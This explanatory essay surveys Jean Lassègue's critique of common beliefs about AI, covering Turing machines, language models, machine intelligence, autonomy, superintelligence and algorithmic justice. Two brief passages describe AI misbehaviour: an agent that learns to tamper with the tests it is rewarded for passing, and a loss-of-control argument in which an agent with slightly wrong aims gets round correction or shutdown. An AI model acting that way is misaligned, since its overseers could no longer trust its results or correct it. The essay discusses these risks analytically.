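# Jean Lassègue's book on common beliefs about artificial intelligence

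## The book, its author and its intended readers

Jean Lassègue is a French philosopher who works on the history of writing and computation, and much of his research concerns the British mathematician Alan Turing. His short book for general readers discusses common beliefs about artificial intelligence (AI) one by one: that machines are intelligent, that they are autonomous, that superintelligence is coming and that machines will replace humans. In French, such a belief is called an *idée reçue* (received idea), one that people widely repeat without examining it.

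A dozen searches found no publisher's page, library record, extract, review or interview for the book, so its exact title, publisher, date, length, price, chapter order and chapter wording remain unconfirmed. This account of Lassègue's arguments is therefore based on his other work, mainly a longer book from 2025, and the short book may present them differently.

The book is easy to confuse with *Intelligence artificielle*, a book in the same genre by the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia. *Intelligence artificielle* challenges a somewhat different list of beliefs: that AI reproduces the activity of the brain, that computers never make mistakes, and that people will end up as their slaves.

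The four beliefs on Lassègue's list call for different kinds of evidence. Whether machines are intelligent depends partly on what "intelligent" means, so experiments alone cannot settle it. "Autonomy" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean choosing one's own goals or merely working for hours without supervision. The arrival of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, is a forecast that events could confirm or refute. Replacement is partly a forecast too, but it also depends on what employers, courts and governments decide to hand over to machines. A philosopher with Lassègue's training has most to offer on the meaning and history of these words.

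### Lassègue's work

In February 2025 Lassègue was a research director in philosophy at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and a member of the Centre Georg Simmel at the EHESS, a graduate school of social sciences in Paris. These details come from Inalco's *IA, société et sciences de la culture* (2025), the programme of a round table in which he took part. It describes his subject as "symbolic mediations", in particular the systems people use to write languages and numbers, and his research as ranging from the exact sciences to law.

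Much of Lassègue's work concerns Turing, including a book. *Lassègue Jean*, his author page at Intellectica, a French journal of cognitive science, lists four entries, three of which are articles on Turing. One follows Turing from logic to morphogenesis, the process by which living things take on their shape. Another, written with the mathematician Giuseppe Longo, has in its title *captation d'héritage*, a legal phrase for getting hold of an inheritance by improper means. The phrase suggests a quarrel over who may claim Turing as an ancestor. People who know Turing only as a founder of AI tend to overlook his late work on biological form, which used continuous equations and had little to do with machines that read symbols on a tape.

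Lassègue has also long collaborated with the jurist Antoine Garapon, writing with him on digital justice (the use of computation in legal work) and on how digital technology affects politics. This collaboration explains why his writing on AI often turns to law, where most philosophers would use chess or translation as examples.

### *L'empire du numérique*

Lassègue states his position most fully in *L'empire du numérique. De l'alphabet à l'IA* (The Empire of the Digital: From the Alphabet to AI), written with Longo and published in March 2025 (Presses Universitaires de France, 2025). Its central thesis is that digital technology is above all a form of alphabetic writing.

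In a passage quoted at the front of the book, Leibniz reasons that if letters can express all human knowledge, then one can calculate the number of truths people are capable of. With 26 letters and a space, for example, there are 27 to the power of 2,000 possible pages of 2,000 characters, a number with 2,863 digits. That total includes every page of that length that anyone could write in those characters, but it counts meaningful pages and gibberish alike. Lassègue and Longo pair the passage with a remark by the mathematician René Thom, who called the logicians' ideal of eliminating meaning in favour of truth alone a philosophical misreading.

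Lassègue and Longo describe a computer as a machine that rewrites strings of characters. The strings that make up a program change other strings, which may themselves be programs. Compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions a processor can carry out, work this way, as do operating systems. They grant that deep learning, the technique behind current AI, also draws on the mathematics of continuous quantities, such as differential equations. But everything must still be turned into sequences of 0 and 1 before the machine can work on it.

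Lassègue and Longo say that people wrongly conclude from the success of this encoding that "everything is code" or "everything is calculation", including human intelligence and the growth of an embryo from its DNA. This is computational reductionism, the view that thought, life or social judgement is nothing more than computation. They accept that writing and calculation are deeply entangled, but deny that this is a reason to base a theory of what exists on them. They are right that the inference fails, since a computer can encode a map of a coastline without the coastline being a code. But the conclusion could still be true, and whether thought in particular is a kind of computation needs a separate argument.

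The book's seven chapters cover much more than AI. The first criticises what the authors call the ideology of the digital world, which they see as a return of Pythagoreanism, the ancient doctrine that things are fundamentally numbers. Its examples come from biology and law. The next two chapters are about writing and space, and discuss the Greek alphabet at length and the Korean alphabet more briefly. The fourth and fifth move from Renaissance machines to neural networks. The sixth deals with antidemocratic tendencies in digitisation, and the last with how to build a human world that includes digital tools. The last chapter also discusses the imitation game, Turing's 1950 test in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by written answers alone.

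Lassègue and Longo call their approach critical in Kant's sense, meaning that it looks for the conditions that make a thing possible. Kant looked for those conditions in the faculties of an individual mind, whereas they look in history and society. They say explicitly that they are not campaigning against the technology. They sometimes worked at a distance, and say they could not have written the book without a shared server and video calls. They also call digital tools an incomparable help in medical diagnosis, astronomy and climate prediction.

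They also make two less expected concessions. They argue that mechanisation helped to make slavery illegitimate, so anyone judging the latest phase of mechanisation should remember what machines replaced, even though today's machines also depend on underqualified and often invisible workers. And they admit to writing from wealthy countries with functioning courts. Where justice is corrupt or schools lack resources, people may welcome digital tools as a form of emancipation, and the authors think that demand deserves consideration.

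The book contains no equations, and its authors say that its theory of knowledge is not technical. They also rightly warn that readers will have to go deeply into fields from logic to the social sciences. A short book on common beliefs has to leave out most of that material.

Lassègue and Longo have both since contributed to the collective volume *Penser l'intelligence artificielle* (Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux, 2026). EUR ArTeC (2026), a French graduate school for the arts and technology, presents the volume in its press sheet as a way to think about AI between blind fascination and irrational rejection. Lassègue and Longo describe their own position in similar terms.

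### What a Turing machine does

Much of Lassègue's argument goes back to a 1936 paper in which Turing set out to say exactly what it is to calculate by following rules. His answer was an imaginary device, the Turing machine. It has a tape, as long as the work requires, divided into squares that each hold at most one symbol. A head reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a table of rules specifies, for each state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

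Six rules are enough to add one to a number in binary notation, where 1011 stands for eleven. The head starts on the leftmost digit, in the state "seek".

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | 0 | 0 | right | seek |
| seek | 1 | 1 | right | seek |
| seek | blank | blank | left | carry |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | none | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | stop |

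If the tape reads 1011, the head moves to the right-hand end, turns back, changes the last two 1s to 0s, then changes the 0 it meets to 1 and stops. The tape now reads 1100, which is twelve in binary. The table specifies only marks and moves, so a reader has to know binary notation to see an addition in it. In their fourth chapter, Lassègue and Longo call devices of this kind "machines with marks" and treat them under the heading of rewriting.

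Turing then showed how to build a single "universal" machine that reads any other machine's table of rules and does what that machine would have done. This works because a table of rules is text, so it can be written on a tape. The table serves as a program, stored in the same form as the data it works on. All modern computers rely on this idea. Given enough tape and time, a Turing machine can compute whatever a digital computer can.

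In the same paper, Turing proved that no machine of this kind can examine every other machine's table and correctly determine, in each case, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol. Some precise questions therefore have no general mechanical method for answering them. The implications for human minds are much less clear, since nobody has shown that people can answer all such questions either.

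### How a language model produces text

Chatbots and AI agents run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In a note on AI, SNCS-FSU (2026), a French researchers' union, describes them as based on the probability of the next word. Delahaye wrote in a French popular-science article of January 2024 that the techniques behind chatbots are complex and sometimes secret, but that a general reader can follow the main principles.

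If the text so far is "The judge read the", the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. In an invented example with only three candidates, "verdict" might get 0.7, "letter" 0.2 and "menu" 0.1. The program then draws one at random according to these probabilities, so it would pick "verdict" about seven times in ten. It can also always take the likeliest word, but that tends to produce duller prose. If it draws "verdict", it adds the word to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for what follows "The judge read the verdict", perhaps 0.6 for "aloud", 0.3 for "slowly" and 0.1 for "twice".

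Repeating this step produces a sentence, then a page. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "verdict aloud" has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. Each choice changes the probabilities of all later ones. If the program had drawn "menu", the sentence would suggest a restaurant, and "aloud" would be much less likely. At each step, real models choose among many thousands of tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words.

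The probabilities come from training. The model is given a stretch of real text with the next token hidden and predicts that token. The lower the probability it gave the true token, the larger the penalty. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.36 for a probability of 0.7 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

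In later rounds of training, developers reward the model for answers that people prefer or that pass a check, such as code that runs correctly. The probabilities then reflect what earned a reward as well as what people tend to write, so the common description of a chatbot as a summary of the internet's habits is out of date. To make an agent, developers let some of the model's text serve as commands. Another program carries out the commands and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there, for hours if the task requires it.

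Apart from the random draw, each of these steps is arithmetic on encoded numbers, and a Turing machine could carry it out very slowly. Lassègue and Longo's description of computing as rewriting therefore still applies to the newest systems. But it applies equally well to a pocket calculator, and it does not explain what a model must have learned to give "verdict" 0.7 and "menu" 0.1. *Robots parleurs* (Anselin, 2026) reviews a book on that question by Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher with a popular YouTube channel. Giraud's opening thesis is that humans have lost their monopoly on language. In Anselin's summary, the new systems do not repeat fragments of learned text at random, and seem to build an internal representation of what they are talking about.

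## Philosophical arguments about machine intelligence and autonomy

Lassègue's case against the belief that machines are intelligent, as he develops it in his longer works, does not depend on a list of tasks that computers fail at. It concerns what a computer does when it succeeds. In outline:

1. A computer rewrites marks by rules that take no account of what the marks mean.
2. The marks have meaning only because people have used them, over a long shared history, to say things to one another.
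3. Intelligence includes making and changing meanings, and rewriting marks does neither.
4. So a computer is not intelligent, however useful its output.

Nobody who knows how computers work disputes that they rewrite marks in this way. The claim that rewriting marks can never amount to making meaning is much harder to establish. Lassègue reaches it through the history of writing, which is an unusual approach.

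### From the alphabet to the computer

In *L'alphabet de l'esprit* (The Alphabet of the Mind), an early draft of the introduction to their 2025 book, Lassègue and Longo adopt the historian Clarisse Herrenschmidt's hypothesis that digital technology is the latest stage in a history of writing that goes back 53 centuries. They give the alphabet a decisive part in that history. The Semitic alphabets that preceded the Greek one recorded mainly consonants. If English worked that way, "rd" could stand for "read", "ride", "road" or "rude", and readers would have to work out the word from the sense of the sentence. The Greeks added letters for vowels, so anyone who knew the letters could read a text aloud without understanding it, as an English speaker can more or less do with Latin. In the finished book, Lassègue and Longo speak of the "graphic completeness" of Greek writing, which presumably matters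 to them because it let people handle writing correctly while ignoring its meaning.

In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to make mathematics certain by turning proof into a procedure on strings of symbols that a machine could in principle carry out. Turing replied to that programme in his 1936 paper. The "computer" in the paper is a person who works on paper ruled in squares, like a child's arithmetic book, and pays no attention to what the symbols mean. In *Actualité de Turing*, Longo and Lassègue (2020) point out that Turing describes a man who makes himself into a machine, rather than a machine that becomes human.

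They also stress that Turing set out to prove a limit on what machines can compute. His proof uses a "diagonal" construction, given here in modern terms. Every machine's table of rules is a finite text, so one can number all the machines. Define a function g as follows. For each number n, give the nth machine the input n. If it stops with a number as its output, g(n) is that number plus one, and otherwise g(n) is 0. Suppose that some machine, say the 50th, computed g. Given the input 50, it would have to output g(50). But g(50) is by definition one more than whatever the 50th machine outputs for 50, which is a contradiction. So no machine computes g, even though g can be defined in a few lines. In 1950 Turing pointed out that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits.

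Between 1936 and 1940 logicians showed that several very different formal systems, including Turing's, define exactly the same class of functions. Longo and Lassègue think this class captures something about writing, rather than about the universe as many people believe. They describe it as what stays constant across systems that turn strings of signs into other strings, and say that only "mystics" mistake it for an absolute. They conclude that calculation is an interface that captures only what is formal and discrete in a phenomenon. But neither a result about formal systems nor the history of the alphabet can settle whether a computer could reproduce what a brain does.

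Lassègue and Michel De Glas's preferred example of form without code comes from Turing's late work. In 1952 Turing showed how two chemicals that react and spread through tissue at different speeds can turn a nearly uniform state into a regular pattern, such as spots or stripes. No list of instructions in the tissue describes the pattern. Lassègue and De Glas call this the "unwritten emergence of forms" in the title of an article in Intellectica. It is a good counterexample to the claim that everything in biology is code, but a weaker argument against machine intelligence. A computer that simulates Turing's spots does not colour an animal's skin, but a computer that simulates addition actually adds. The example therefore helps Lassègue only if thinking is more like growing spots than like adding, which is what the two sides disagree about.

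### AI as a project of encoding

Lassègue (2019), in *L'Intelligence artificielle, technologie de la vision numérique du monde*, applies this account of computing to AI as a field. He describes AI's aims, its relation to calculation, its methods of investigation and the knowledge it produces. It helps to keep these separate because a program that finds tumours on scans may produce sound medical knowledge although nobody built it to explain how a radiologist thinks.

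Lassègue then proposes the general hypothesis that AI aims to confirm the alphabetic and digital view of the world that computing has spread. If so, people should be slow to treat the successful encoding of chess or conversation as an independent discovery about intelligence, since encoding was the plan from the start. This is a fair warning about motives, but a biased research programme can still be right, and this one could have failed. For decades no program could hold an ordinary conversation, and critics reasonably counted that as evidence against the research programme, so its later success must also count as some evidence in its favour.

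### The imitation game

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing thought the question whether machines can think "too meaningless" to discuss and replaced it with a question about a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of a questioner, who sends them questions and gets typed answers. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the questioner. Turing then asks whether the questioner will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. Read strictly, this means that if men fool the questioner in 30 games out of 100, the machine has to do about as well. Most later versions leave out the man's attempt and test only whether a judge can tell a machine from a person.

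In *Imitating Gender as a Measure for Artificial Intelligence*, Shah and Warwick (2016) list a 1996 paper by Lassègue among those that treat gender as an important feature of Turing's imitation game. The argument they report for this view is that the game tests intelligence better when a man and a machine both impersonate a woman.

In later work, Lassègue and Longo divide Turing's career into three phases, in each of which he imagined himself as what he was studying: a machine in 1936, a man, woman or machine in 1950, and a growing biological form in 1952. In *Doing Justice to the Imitation Game*, Lassègue argues that formalist readers miss crucial points in Turing's thinking. He sees Turing's 1950 paper as work in progress on the notion of form, and denies that it is the founding document of "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind.

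Longo adds, in *Laplace, Turing et la géométrie impossible du "jeu de l'imitation"*, that the game requires a discrete machine to imitate a continuous system, the brain. Anyone who knows a discrete machine's state and rules can work out its next state exactly. With continuous quantities, small errors may grow until prediction fails, even when the law is simple and deterministic. For example, if a number x between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced with 4x(1 − x), an error in x doubles on average at each step. An initial error of one part in 10¹⁶, roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, therefore ruins the prediction after about fifty steps.

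Turing had considered this difficulty. He granted that the nervous system is not a discrete machine but replied that the questioner could not exploit the difference. An analogue machine that calculates pi will give slightly varying answers, and a digital one can mimic it by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a probability of perhaps 0.55 for 3.14 and smaller ones for the others. The reply is a good one, because a machine can imitate a person by doing something a person might have done, without predicting what one particular brain will do next, which no human imitator could do either.

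The evidence about what Turing himself believed is mixed. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes a 1948 report in which he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on its properties. That fits Lassègue's view that Turing was not proposing a purely formal criterion. But in 1950 Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, and he answered nine objections. He is unlikely to have done so if machine thought had been a side issue for him. If Lassègue is right about Turing, believers in machine intelligence can no longer claim Turing's support, but their arguments are unaffected.

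### Correlation and novelty

In *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, a chapter in the collective volume *Penser l'intelligence artificielle*, Longo accepts that the output of language models is often new and unpredictable but denies that it is creative. He argues that people write sentences in particular circumstances and that each sentence has a history. The model's mathematics leaves out those histories and represents words as interchangeable points linked by probabilities. The program then looks for strong correlations, with some randomness that, in his view, developers add to give an illusion of creativity. Like a hurricane, the output is unique and nobody can predict its exact form, but it has invented nothing. Longo says people find sense in the model's strings of words the same way they see an aunt's profile or an elephant in a cloud.

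He contrasts this with a jazz singer who risks a new variation on a standard in front of an audience, and with the astronomers who chose to describe the planets from the standpoint of the Sun, though no data forced them to. He thinks this kind of novelty is rooted in the history of living bodies that move through space.

The cloud is a poor comparison for a chatbot's output. A cloud looks like an elephant briefly, from one side, and nobody can ask it what elephants eat. A chatbot's answers about elephants mostly hold up under further questions, which a reader's generosity cannot fully explain. Longo could better reply that the sense in the output comes from people who wrote sensible things about elephants. It no doubt does, but that does not rule out understanding, since a child in Oslo also gets most of their knowledge of elephants from other people and still understands it.

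Turing addressed an older version of this argument, Ada Lovelace's claim in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could not originate anything. He replied that machines often surprised him. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act of his own, which is close to what Longo says about clouds. Turing answered that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the source is a machine, a book or another person.

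Longo also argues that methods based on probability and optimisation push models towards averages, a sort of mechanised common sense. The argument fits a model that has learned only to predict text, but it fits less well once developers reward correct answers, because an unusual solution that works then scores higher than a typical one that fails.

His mathematical claims have held up worst. He writes that any new proof requires inventing new concepts and structures, and that language models cannot produce the proofs by contradiction that classical logic needs. AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures, so either new proofs do not always need new concepts, or machines can invent them. Longo could still say that a machine risks nothing and has no life for its discoveries to belong to. That may well be true, but this difference between machines and people does not show that machines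 lack intelligence.

### Whether rewriting signs rules out understanding

Apart from its history of writing, Lassègue's argument resembles one that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book, in much the same position as Turing's clerk with his squared paper. The man matches shapes to produce written answers that Chinese readers find sensible, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules would not understand them either.

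Functionalists reject the inference. They hold that a state is mental because of its causal role, that is, what causes it, which other states it leads to and how it affects behaviour. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury normally causes and that leads to distress and avoidance. Anything with the right organisation can therefore be in pain, or can think, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. On this view, Searle was wrong to look for understanding in the man, who is only one component of a larger system, just as a single neuron is only one component of a brain that understands Chinese.

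At one level of description a computer only manipulates signs, but at a similar level a brain only moves chemicals and electrical charges, and meaning plays no part in the laws of chemistry. If that description of the brain does not rule out understanding, neither does the description of the computer. To reach his conclusion, Lassègue needs the further premise that nothing that works by manipulating signs can understand. Functionalists deny that premise, so as a proof his argument assumes what it should establish.

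Functionalists also have something left to prove, because good answers do not guarantee the right organisation. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up every reply in a table of all possible conversations of a certain length. It would do well in the imitation game, but few people would say it thinks. Real language models cannot work like that, since the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. They must use a more compact method, and whether it counts as understanding depends on what researchers find inside the models.

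Turing replied to a 1949 speech by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who refused to equate machine and brain until a machine wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt and not "by the chance fall of symbols". Turing pointed out that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that anyone thinks is to be that person, though in practice people politely assume that others do. He then imagined an examiner questioning a machine about Shakespeare's line on a summer's day. The machine explains that "a spring day" would spoil the metre, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody would want to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call such answers mere contrivance. They would be strong evidence that the machine understood words, but only weak evidence that it felt anything, and Turing admitted that consciousness remained something of a mystery.

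In *L'alphabet de l'esprit*, Lassègue and Longo answer the functionalists with an argument Searle did not use. They object to projecting the computer into the mind. People who do this, they say, forget that digital technology came out of a long collective history. They also reduce the mind to what goes on in one head, where it starts to look like a computer, usually an inferior one. A functionalist who compares one brain with one machine leaves out the community, which has to keep reworking its public signs so that they continue to carry meaning.

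The most interesting part of their position, the idea that meaning lies in shared use, can work in the machine's favour. If the idea is right, lacking a private inner grasp of meaning cannot disqualify a chatbot. The test would be whether it takes part in the use, with people correcting it, holding it to what it said earlier or picking up its phrases. To some extent they already do. Longo would exclude it because he thinks sense begins with an organism acting in space. But then the argument depends on the body, and the long history of the alphabet adds little to it.

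### Two senses of autonomy

Setting one's own ends or laws, which is close to what the Greek roots of "autonomy" say, is philosophical autonomy. Working for hours without supervision is only operational autonomy. Lassègue's account of computing gives him grounds to deny machines only philosophical autonomy:

1. An autonomous being sets its own ends.
2. A computer follows rules towards ends that people have given it.
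3. So a computer is not autonomous.

None of this is an argument against operational autonomy, which was part of the theory from the start. In 1936 Turing distinguished automatic machines, whose every move follows from their rules and current state, from choice machines, which stop at certain points and wait for an outside operator to decide. Today the term "Turing machine" refers to the automatic kind. Lassègue's view is consistent with an AI agent that works on software all night without asking anyone for input.

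The mistake is to confuse the two senses. La Vie des idées (2025) notes that the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon was already criticising a "mythical representation of the robot" in the 1960s. People who think this way treat machines as human doubles and tacitly credit them with a soul and a separate, autonomous existence. An agent's existence is not separate, since it needs servers, electricity and someone to start it. But dependence alone does little to show that it lacks autonomy, since a judge also depends on farmers and power stations and can still decide a case for herself.

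The weak point in the argument is the claim that people give the machine its ends. That is true of a machine that follows six rules written by a person. Developers of a language model choose what to reward, but nobody writes down the resulting dispositions, which may not be the ones the developers wanted. An agent rewarded when its code passes tests may learn to tamper with the tests. No one gave it that end, but it did not set the end for itself in Kant's sense either, because that would require the ability to consider a principle and bind itself to it for a reason. Lassègue's conclusion can still hold, but it needs a better premise than "people set the goals".

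Determinism does not show that machines lack autonomy. Many philosophers hold that a person whose every choice has a prior cause can still be autonomous, and random draws make a program harder to predict but no freer. Getting its aims from outside does not rule out a model's autonomy either, since people get theirs from evolution and their parents. Autonomy seems to depend on whether a being can examine the aims it has received and revise them for reasons. Chatbots do produce criticism of their own instructions, but whether this is real examination or only the kind of text that examination produces depends on whether they understand what they write. Lassègue's answer on autonomy can therefore be no stronger than his answer on intelligence.

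Accepting both answers gives no reason to feel safe around an unsupervised agent. A driverless car can run a person over even though it doesn't set its own goals.

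## Historical and political arguments about superintelligence, replacement and risk

In his longer works, Lassègue seems to worry more about courts and governments than about machines escaping human control. Neither the introduction to his 2025 book with Longo nor any of its chapter headings mentions superintelligence or human extinction. In the introduction, he and Longo describe a "brutal offensive" by some global digital tools against the rule of law. They do not argue there that an AI catastrophe is impossible, or accuse companies of inventing the danger to promote their products. It is unconfirmed whether his short book on common beliefs about AI goes further.

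### Superintelligence and limits

Lassègue and Longo write that a body of knowledge becomes a science only when people assess its limits. They think this awareness is missing for digital technology, and that its absence feeds what they call the ideology of the digital. This criticism clearly applies to the forecast that more computing will keep bringing more intelligence without limit, and it is probably Lassègue's best reason for calling the arrival of superintelligence a received idea.

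AI came to public attention suddenly, as Andler and Khamassi (2026) write in *IA, quo vadis ?*, but it already had a long history. The same is true of the idea of superintelligence. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that once machines had started to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing took the idea seriously with nothing to sell, which makes it harder to dismiss as recent marketing.

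I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, gave the idea its standard form in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Whether an explosion would occur depends on how long each step takes. Suppose the first machine needs ten months to design its successor, and each later machine needs only 80 per cent as long as its predecessor. The steps take 10, 8, 6.4 months and so on, and an infinite number of them would take only 50 months in total. But if the easy improvements run out and each step takes 25 per cent longer than the last, the machines complete only three steps in those 50 months.

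The first series can't continue forever, since chips take time to make and experiments take time to run. Lassègue's insistence on limits is a good answer to anyone who expects infinite progress. But superintelligence requires only that progress stop well above the human level, and knowing that a limit exists doesn't show where it is. Turing's theorem about what machines cannot compute doesn't rule it out either, since a machine subject to the theorem could still outdo every living mathematician.

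### Replacement and the courts

Lassègue contributed to a collective volume, edited by Alombert and colleagues, that its publisher presents as opposing talk of a "great technological replacement". The phrase alludes to the "great replacement", a far-right conspiracy theory about immigration, and so presents the fear of machines as a similar panic. Lassègue and Longo credit mechanisation with helping to make slavery illegitimate, so Lassègue can hardly hold that machines never replace people. He makes a stronger case when he asks which activities people ought not to hand over to them.

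His main example is judging. With Garapon, a former judge, he wrote *Justice digitale* (2018), whose subtitle refers to a "graphic revolution", meaning a change in writing itself. Courts have always depended on writing that somebody reads and argues about aloud. A trial also takes place in a room where the parties appear, each side speaks in turn, and at a certain moment the judge ends the argument and decides. Lassègue and Longo say that digital writing does not depend on the space and time through which people make sense of experience. Their sixth chapter traces a path from the alphabet to "mechanised law", with sections on the shift from hearing to seeing and on whether the nation is being privatised.

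Software that predicts court rulings is one example of what could go wrong. In an invented case, a woman believes that her employer dismissed her unfairly. Her lawyer enters the facts, and the program finds 200 similar cases, of which employees won 140, so it gives her a 70 per cent chance of winning. But she worked for a very small firm, and employees won only 27 of the 60 cases in this group that involved very small firms, or 45 per cent. Both figures are correct. To choose between them, someone has to decide whether the size of the firm matters to the fairness of the dismissal, which is a legal question that cannot be settled by counting cases.

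Two French appeal courts, in Rennes and Douai, tried a program of this type in 2017. According to the Council of Europe's 2018 ethical charter on AI in courts, the trial showed that the program added nothing to the judges' work. It did not distinguish words that merely occurred in the rulings from the reasons that decided them. This fits Lassègue's account of machines that handle marks without regard to meaning. But the evidence is old and concerns a weak program, and current language models are much better at telling a decisive reason from a passing mention.

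The political difficulty would remain even with a better program, because predictions can change what they predict. Suppose that judges' awards in comparable cases typically differ from the median by €8,000, and that each judge who sees the median moves halfway towards it. After one round the typical difference is €4,000, and after three it is €1,000. The program now appears far more accurate, although nobody has found a better reason for awarding one sum instead of another. Lawyers will also advise clients to drop a type of claim that has succeeded only five times in a hundred, so the courts will hear fewer such cases and have fewer chances to change their minds.

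In 2019, France made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions. The law protects individual judges from profiling, but it does not address the pressure to conform to averages calculated without naming anyone.

There are good arguments for the software. If two judges award very different sums for the same injury, one of the claimants has been treated unjustly, and a published average at least lets people see this. Courts used tables and scales long before AI. A claimant who cannot afford a lawyer may learn from a cheap program that the employer's offer is far too low. Lassègue and Longo partly concede this when they say that people with corrupt courts may have good reason to want digital tools.

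The remaining argument is about authority. A losing party is entitled to reasons from someone who is responsible for the decision and whom a higher court can overrule. A language model can write reasons, often good ones, but nobody can hold it responsible for them. The state can still require a human judge to sign, but a judge with 80 files a day and a draft ruling already on the screen may sign without judging. This is Lassègue's best argument about replacement because it holds even if the machines are good at the work, since better drafts make it more tempting to sign them unread.

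### French critics of the AI myth

Other French critics have dealt more directly with superintelligence. In *Le mythe de la Singularité*, Ganascia (2017) attacked the idea of a coming moment when machines escape human control and understanding. Among other things, he objected to extrapolating from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, because a past regularity in engineering is not a law of nature. He was right about that, but AI has since advanced through better methods and the use of many more chips, as well as through denser chips, so a slowdown in Moore's law would not have been enough to stop it.

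Alombert (2025), in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, argues that people tacitly credit all kinds of devices with mental abilities when they speak of smart cities, machine learning and conversational agents. She sees the term "artificial intelligence" as a symptom of the same habit. She then asks whether people could produce AI collectively, to escape the hold of private companies that run it opaquely. Lassègue and Longo similarly end their book by discussing digital "commons" and fairer access to resources. Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine (2026), in the conversation *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, treat AI as more than a matter of risks and opportunities because it also brings psychological and social changes. Alombert's advice about words is sound, but it has little bearing on danger, since a program that can break into a hospital's computers can do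 so whether or not people call it intelligent.

The journalist Will Douglas Heaven makes a harsher criticism, which Guillaud (2025) presents to French readers in *Intelligence artificielle générale*. Heaven compares belief in artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to a conspiracy theory. Both rely on a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, promise a better future that depends on uncovering hidden truths, and offer hope of rescue from the world's horrors. The first resemblance is the most damaging, since forecasters who keep moving their dates never have to admit a mistake. But a forecast about what machines will do by a given year can still prove right or wrong, while a conspiracy theory explains away contrary evidence as the work of the conspirators.

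NVO, the magazine of the CGT trade union, makes the charge of promotion in *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026). The article describes the fear of extinction as a belief that research has tirelessly refuted and that lets technology giants steer public debate and influence regulation. The claim about technology giants is plausible, but no research has refuted the possibility of extinction, and many AI researchers take it seriously.

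Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) is closer to Lassègue's approach. It reviews five scenarios, including an AI that turns the planet into paperclip factories and an algorithm that sets off a nuclear war. It suggests that the most credible danger may be the damage AI does to societies through unemployment, disinformation and division. That danger may be the most likely, but a less likely one can still deserve more attention if it is much worse.

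These critics belong to different camps. EUR ArTeC's list of the volume's contributors includes Félix Tréguer, who studies state surveillance, and Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who has warned for years that recommendation algorithms are already dangerous and out of control.

### Why danger does not require understanding

The main argument for taking loss of control seriously makes no claim about minds:

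1. Developers build agents that pursue goals through long tasks, because such agents are useful.
2. Training gives an agent aims that only approximate the ones its developers wanted.
3. With almost any aim, an agent will achieve more if it keeps running, keeps the same aim and has more resources.
4. So a capable agent with slightly wrong aims will tend to get round attempts to correct it or switch it off.
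5. If it is more capable than its supervisors, it may succeed.

The paperclip story is a simplified version of this argument. The AI in it has an aim that takes no account of people, and people are in the way. It doesn't hate anyone and need not feel or understand anything. The argument requires only operational autonomy, so it is not weakened if Lassègue is right that machines do not set their own ends.

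Critics can dispute the steps themselves. An agent that has learned to finish separate tasks may have no lasting aim to protect, in which case the third step does not apply to it. The errors in the second step may be small enough for developers to find and fix. Supervisors can use other AI systems to watch the agent, so they don't have to match its ability on their own. These are good objections, and they all depend on how actual systems behave.

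Lassègue could reply that real understanding matters because a machine without it will fail in unfamiliar circumstances. That is a prediction about performance, and every success in an unfamiliar situation counts against it. If he says instead that a machine could do everything a person does and still understand nothing, those successes don't count against his thesis, but the thesis no longer gives any reason to think people are protected from the machine.

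If companies profit from fear of AI, their warnings are weak evidence of danger, but they are not a reason to think the danger less likely. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is serious, and that company leaders would issue warnings with a probability of 0.8 if it were serious and 0.6 if it were not, because warnings bring publicity and suggest a powerful product. On hearing a warning, the reader should raise the estimate from 10 to about 13 per cent. If the warning came from people who were just as likely to warn of a serious danger but would raise a false alarm only one time in ten, the estimate should rise to about 47 per cent.

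### Calls to slow down

By 2026 many of the people who build these systems were giving such warnings. In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow the process Good had described, in which AI builds better AI.

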